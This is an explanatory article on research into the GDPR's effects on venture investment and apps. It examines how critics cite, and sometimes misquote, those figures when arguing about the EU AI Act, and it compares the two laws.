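The most dramatic estimates concern mobile apps. Janßen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel examined 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. Their abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (2022), says the GDPR led about a third of available apps to exit, and that the entry of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. But this is a before-and-after comparison with no control group, and Reason's *Study* points out that Google and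 Apple introduced their own privacy rules, which also affected which apps could stay in their stores.

Johnson finds that most of the research reports harm to companies, particularly small ones and those that depend on data. But one study found that news and media websites produced as much new content as before, and the evidence on innovation is mixed. Since studies using many different methods found harm, it would be surprising if the GDPR had no effect on venture investment. However, these studies can't show whether the fall in deals was closer to 10% or 26%.

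### Less investment and less welfare

Even a precise estimate of lost deals would not show whether the GDPR left Europeans worse off. Jia and colleagues acknowledge this in the 2018 paper, noting that people could benefit if some of the companies that failed to raise money would have done harm. Investors can also put the money they withhold from one venture into something else, so the loss to society is the difference between what the venture would have achieved and what the money achieves instead. That difference could be small for a marginal advertising start-up and very large for a company that would have transformed an industry.

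Janßen and colleagues used a model of supply and demand for apps to estimate that the GDPR reduces consumer surplus (the value people get from apps beyond what they pay) by about a third in the long run. Launches of apps that became popular fell nearly as much as launches overall, so the law also kept out apps that people would have wanted. Quan found a 6% drop in app ratings among EU consumers, who can choose to share less data. *A Report Card on the Impact of Europe’s Privacy Regulation (GDPR)*, an article in the George Mason Law Review, argues on similar grounds that lost innovation can harm users even if their privacy improves.

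The benefits are harder to measure, and Johnson suggests that economists may have neglected them. One of the better indicators is data storage on Microsoft's cloud service. In the second year after the GDPR's rollout, EU companies stored 26% less data than their US counterparts, relative to the period before. Storing less data leaves less to leak or misuse, but the figure doesn't measure how much people value the change.

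A survey of Polish university students before the GDPR implied that four of its new data rights were worth €6.50 per person per month. For the roughly 510 million people then living in the EU, that would come to about €40 billion a year. Students' answers to a hypothetical question are a weak basis for such a figure, and people often say they value privacy more than their behaviour suggests. Still, even a quarter of that amount would be large enough to matter in judging whether the GDPR was worth its cost.

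## How have the findings been used against the EU AI Act?

Critics of the EU AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose, cite the venture studies to predict its effects. They argue that if one demanding technology law, the GDPR, drove investors away from European start-ups, another will do the same and leave the largest companies stronger. Several texts that cite the studies in this debate misstate a figure, usually by reporting a fall in the number of deals as a fall in the amount invested.

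### What the critics quote

In September 2025 ITIF, the think tank behind the 2018 "more than 50 percent" figure, summarised the June 2025 follow-up on US investors. It gave the two main percentages, 21% for the number of US-led deals and 13% for the money in them, and noted that the effect had weakened over time. But it said the number of US-led deals in the EU was 21% lower than the number of deals in the US, whereas the study found that US-led deals in the EU fell by 21% relative to a US benchmark.

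ITIF also attributed a loss of $1.6 billion a year to the 13% fall, and described the loss as money that would have come from the US. Jia and colleagues based that figure on all deals with US participation, which include European money too.

*The Constitution of Innovation*, published that November, ties the studies most directly to the AI Act. In it, Garicano, Holmström and Petit (2025) wrote that the GDPR had reduced technology venture investment in the EU by 26% relative to the US. They wrote that the AI Act "follows the same logic" because it sets technical requirements for an emerging technology before Europe has created one major AI company. Luis Garicano is an economist and a former member of the European Parliament, and Bengt Holmström shared the 2016 Nobel prize in economics.

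The 26% in the 2021 article refers to the number of deals. Garicano had described it correctly in an earlier post on his blog, Silicon Continent. In *About 'The Constitution of Innovation'*, Mantelero (2025) dismissed that paper as "largely anecdotal". That seems unfair on this point, since the figure comes from a peer-reviewed study. The passage's weakness is its lack of evidence that investors would respond to the GDPR and the AI Act in the same way.

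In December 2025 ITIF wrote that venture capital investment in European technology firms had fallen by 26% relative to the US since the GDPR's enactment, a figure it took from Garicano and colleagues instead of the original article. The studies stop in 2019, when the effect on deals involving US investors was already fading. They don't show that European start-ups still receive a quarter less money than they otherwise would, which a reader would probably conclude from ITIF's wording. Neither of ITIF's items mentions the AI Act, but both published the figures while the EU was debating whether to delay it.

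In *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), the Spanish research foundation Funcas expected the AI Act to affect investment in the near term, citing a "13% reduction in venture capital investment deals" by US investors after the GDPR. The 13% is the fall in dollars invested, so Funcas understated the fall in deals.

However, Funcas does not oppose the Act. It calls the compliance costs "arguably a strategic down payment" on a trusted European market that would depend less on US technology, provided the EU also reforms its capital markets. It argues that delaying the rules would damage the EU's credibility and do little to attract investment. Someone who thinks the benefits are worth a temporary loss of investment can therefore use the same evidence to support the Act.

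Two industry submissions followed in March 2026. In its response to a European Commission consultation on digital rules, Meta (2026) wrote that the "volume" of US venture capital investments in Europe had dropped by more than 20% after the GDPR. A week later, *Seizing the AI Opportunity* (2026), a white paper from the German internet industry association eco, contained the same sentence. "Volume" could mean the number of deals or the amount of money, but the claim is right only for the number of deals. Neither document mentions that the fall is relative to the US. Both then argue that the Commission's proposed changes to the AI Act are too modest.

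Mario Draghi, the most prominent advocate of a delay, used different evidence. His 2024 report on European competitiveness recommended simpler GDPR rules and fewer overlaps with the AI Act, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*. In a September 2025 speech, he called for a pause on the Act's high-risk rules, as Markeviciute (2025) reported for Euronews. On the GDPR, he said in the speech that data costs EU companies 20% more than their US peers, according to Slaughter and May's *Can Brussels change?*. That figure is an estimate of operating costs and does not directly measure venture deals.

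### How similar are the two laws?

Critics argue that the GDPR reduced venture investment and that the AI Act will do the same because it resembles the GDPR. The GDPR probably did reduce the number of deals, although the size of the effect is uncertain, and the AI Act resembles it only partly.

| | GDPR | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Almost any organisation that handles personal data in the EU or about people there | Companies that develop, sell or use AI in the EU, with most duties limited to particular uses and to general-purpose models |
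| Main duties | A lawful basis for using data, access and erasure rights, notice of breaches | A few banned practices; risk management, documentation and human oversight for high-risk systems; disclosure for chatbots and deepfakes; documentation for general-purpose models |
| Maximum fine | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | €35 million or 7% for banned practices, €15 million or 3% for most other violations, whichever is higher |
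| Small companies | Proportionate fines and some relief from record-keeping | The lower of the two maximum fines, simpler documentation, priority access to supervised testing |
| Start dates in the law as adopted | 25 May 2018 for everything | February 2025 for bans, August 2025 for general-purpose models, August 2026 and August 2027 for high-risk systems |

The GDPR and the AI Act differ most in scope. Nearly every start-up with customers holds personal data and so has to deal with the GDPR. The AI Act's heavier duties apply to systems used for purposes such as hiring, credit scoring or medical diagnosis. A company that uses AI to edit video or forecast stock levels has few obligations under the Act. The Act is therefore likely to have a smaller effect than the GDPR on venture investment as a whole, though perhaps a large one on start-ups in the high-risk categories.

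The AI Act's headline fines are higher than the GDPR's, but not for start-ups. A company with €1 million in turnover could in theory be fined up to €20 million under the GDPR, but at most €30,000, or 3% of its turnover, for breaching the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems. An investor who worries that one fine could wipe out a young company has less reason to worry about the AI Act than about the GDPR.

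Compliance costs could matter more than fines. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Documents for the Record* (2025), from a US hearing on AI regulation, include a letter from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups. Engine put the cost of complying with the Act at well over $200,000 initially and nearly $80,000 a year after that. It said a seed-stage start-up has roughly $50,000 a month available to spend, so the initial cost would use up more than four months of funding. But the underlying estimates, from a 2021 study for the Commission, are for setting up and running a quality-management system for high-risk products. A start-up without such products wouldn't need one.

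The AI Act most resembles the GDPR in the uncertainty it creates, because companies had to start preparing before the technical standards it relies on were finished. A start-up that builds on another company's model also depends on that company's documentation, much as app developers once depended on Apple and Facebook.

AI companies must also comply with both the GDPR and the AI Act. Garicano's post on Silicon Continent points out that the GDPR already makes it harder to train AI models by limiting the purpose and quantity of data collection. eco complains that some companies have to assess the same system twice, first for its effect on data protection and again for its effect on fundamental rights. If so, the extra cost of the AI Act depends partly on how well the EU removes such overlaps.

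### Would investors react in the same way?

In their January 2021 summary, Jia, Jin and Wagman asked whether similar data laws in other places would have similar consequences, and answered that it is "difficult to generalize the results outside our statistical framework". They gave the example of California's privacy law, which lets companies collect data unless the customer objects. If the estimates may not apply to other privacy laws, they are even less certain to apply to the AI Act.

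Jia, Jin and Wagman drew the general lesson that a country that relies heavily on foreign investors may lose more venture capital when it tightens its rules. This applies to the EU whether the rules concern data or AI. They also compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country may gain by keeping its rules lax and attracting investors from stricter countries, even if all would be better off under shared strict rules. On this view, a relative fall in EU deals results partly from the EU acting alone and doesn't show that the rules themselves are bad.

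The GDPR's effect on investment faded over time, which suggests that uncertainty caused some of the decline. If so, clear standards and guidance before the AI Act's deadlines should reduce the loss of investment. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the Act's high-risk duties, citing the lack of standards. The duties would apply by December 2027 at the latest for most systems and by August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. But as Funcas argues, changing the dates also creates uncertainty.

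There is little direct evidence yet of the Act's effects. When members of Congress discussed the Act in May 2025, the legal scholar Stavros Gadinis told News From The States that it "hasn't really had the chance to have teeth yet". Even on the original timetable, the first duties for high-risk AI systems would have applied for only four months by December 2026, about as long as the GDPR had been in effect when the data in the 2018 study ended.

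Meta and eco both cite EU-funded research on AI venture funding between 2020 and 2025. American ventures raised €1.33 trillion, of which 34% went to AI, while EU ventures raised €252 billion, of which 18% went to AI. AI therefore received about €450 billion in the US and €45 billion in the EU, a tenfold gap. Most of the period predates the Act, so the figures can't show its effect. The gap also has more to do with Europe's small venture market than with AI specifically, since US ventures raised over five times as much overall, while the share going to AI was a little under twice as large.

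Meta also cites a finding by the investment firm Atomico that 18% of companies with experienced European founders were set up in the US in 2025, almost twice the share in 2016. Founders who considered Europe's regulation restrictive were more likely to relocate. Meta calls this correlation a "direct causal link", but founders who have decided to leave may well describe the rules more harshly.

Patent data are more favourable to Europe. In *Does EU Regulation Stifle Innovation?*, Tomić and Dragičević (2026) examined 4.7 million applications to the European Patent Office and found no absolute decline in EU patenting after the GDPR or the AI Act. They also found that the EU outperformed the US in AI patents. They attribute only about 2% of the gap between EU and US research spending as a share of GDP to the strictness of regulation.

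The patent data are weak evidence about the AI Act. The patent office normally publishes applications 18 months after the first filing, so a dataset released in February 2026 can contain very few inventions from after August 2024, when the Act entered into force. The number of patents could also have risen by less than it would have without the Act. A start-up can fail to raise money without any change in the number of patents, most of which belong to established companies.

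### Do large companies benefit?

Many critics add that regulation protects the largest technology companies. Garicano and colleagues write that the GDPR favours large American companies, which can absorb the compliance costs. *Europe's TechReg Paradox* (2025), published by EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, lists fewer venture deals among the GDPR's effects and argues that the GDPR and the AI Act both reinforce Big Tech's dominance.

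The venture studies can't establish that the GDPR favoured incumbents, because they don't measure market shares. In 2018, deals fell for young companies and fell even more for ventures over nine years old. But those older ventures were still raising venture money, so they are hardly the incumbents that critics have in mind.

Leonid Bershidsky questioned the inference in a 2018 Bloomberg Opinion column, within days of the first paper's release. He noted that Google's and Facebook's revenues had grown at about the same rate in Europe and North America in the third quarter of 2017. A year later, growth in Europe lagged well behind, so the GDPR seemed to have hurt the two companies too. He added that Europeans would probably be no worse off if the start-ups that lost funding were in the business of extracting personal data, although the 2018 paper did not separate ventures by business model.

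Bershidsky was right that the venture data did not show a benefit to incumbents, but his revenue figures don't rule one out. A single quarter's growth can change for many reasons. More importantly, a large company can lose revenue and still gain market share if its rivals lose more. Research on web technology suggests this happened. Silicon Continent summarises a study by Peukert and colleagues in which most providers lost business after the GDPR, while Google lost relatively less and gained share. In another study, by Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, websites used 15% fewer outside technology vendors and market concentration rose by 17%, though the effect later weakened.

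Something similar could happen under the AI Act, because the cost of documenting a high-risk system doesn't shrink in proportion to a company's revenue. But the Act also imposes extra duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models, who are mostly large companies, so on balance it could increase or reduce competition.

### Bradford's reply

The best-known defence of EU regulation comes from Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia. In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation* (2024), she argues that digital regulation does not explain why Europe has produced so few large technology companies. The EU regulated its digital economy only lightly before 2010, yet no European equivalents of Google (founded in 1998) or Facebook (2004) emerged.

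She offers four other explanations:

- Languages, national laws and tax rules divide the European market, so a company in Denmark or Portugal soon outgrows its home country.
- Europe's capital markets are shallow and fragmented. Start-ups depend heavily on bank loans, as The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* summarises the point, and banks take fewer risks than venture funds.
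- Strict bankruptcy laws and a fear of failure discourage people from founding companies.
- Immigration rules make it hard to attract skilled workers from abroad.

Bradford does not dispute the venture research. She cites the 2021 article when she says that start-ups may struggle to raise money if investors take the GDPR's compliance costs into account. She also accepts that the law has burdened small technology companies and may have entrenched the largest ones. She thinks it is too early for firm conclusions about AI. The Act could slow development through compliance costs, or help it by replacing 27 sets of national rules and giving customers more reason to trust AI products.

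Politicians have used her article in the same debates as the critics' figures. Democrats on the House Energy and Commerce Committee entered it into the record of the May 2025 hearing, where Representative Lori Trahan called the supposed conflict between regulation and start-ups "a false choice".

A law can reduce investment without being the reason investment was low to begin with. Suppose American start-ups raise $100 billion and European ones $20 billion, and a new law reduces the European figure to $16 billion. European start-ups have lost a fifth of their funding, which is a serious loss, but the law accounts for only $4 billion of the $84 billion gap. It would be wrong to blame the law for the whole gap, or to conclude from the gap's other causes that the law did no harm.

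Bradford seems to accept this. In a review for Jotwell, Tal Zarsky quotes her as saying that her alternative explanations do not show that "digital regulations could never adversely affect innovation". Her four causes also can't easily explain the drop that Jia, Jin and Wagman measured, since Europe had many languages and strict bankruptcy laws before and after May 2018.

The GDPR's estimated effect on venture investment is small compared with the gap in venture capital between the US and Europe. ITIF puts the cumulative gap at $1.21 trillion from 2015 to 2024, or about $121 billion a year. Jia and colleagues estimate an effect of $1.58 billion a year on deals with US participation, which is 1.3% of the annual gap. That estimate leaves out deals without American investors, so the full effect could be larger, but it would have to be many times larger to explain most of the gap.

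The causes Bradford identifies may still worsen the effect of a new law. If Europe had deeper capital markets, a start-up that lost an American investor could more easily find a European one. This is an argument for the capital-market reforms that both Bradford and Funcas recommend, whatever the EU decides about the AI Act.
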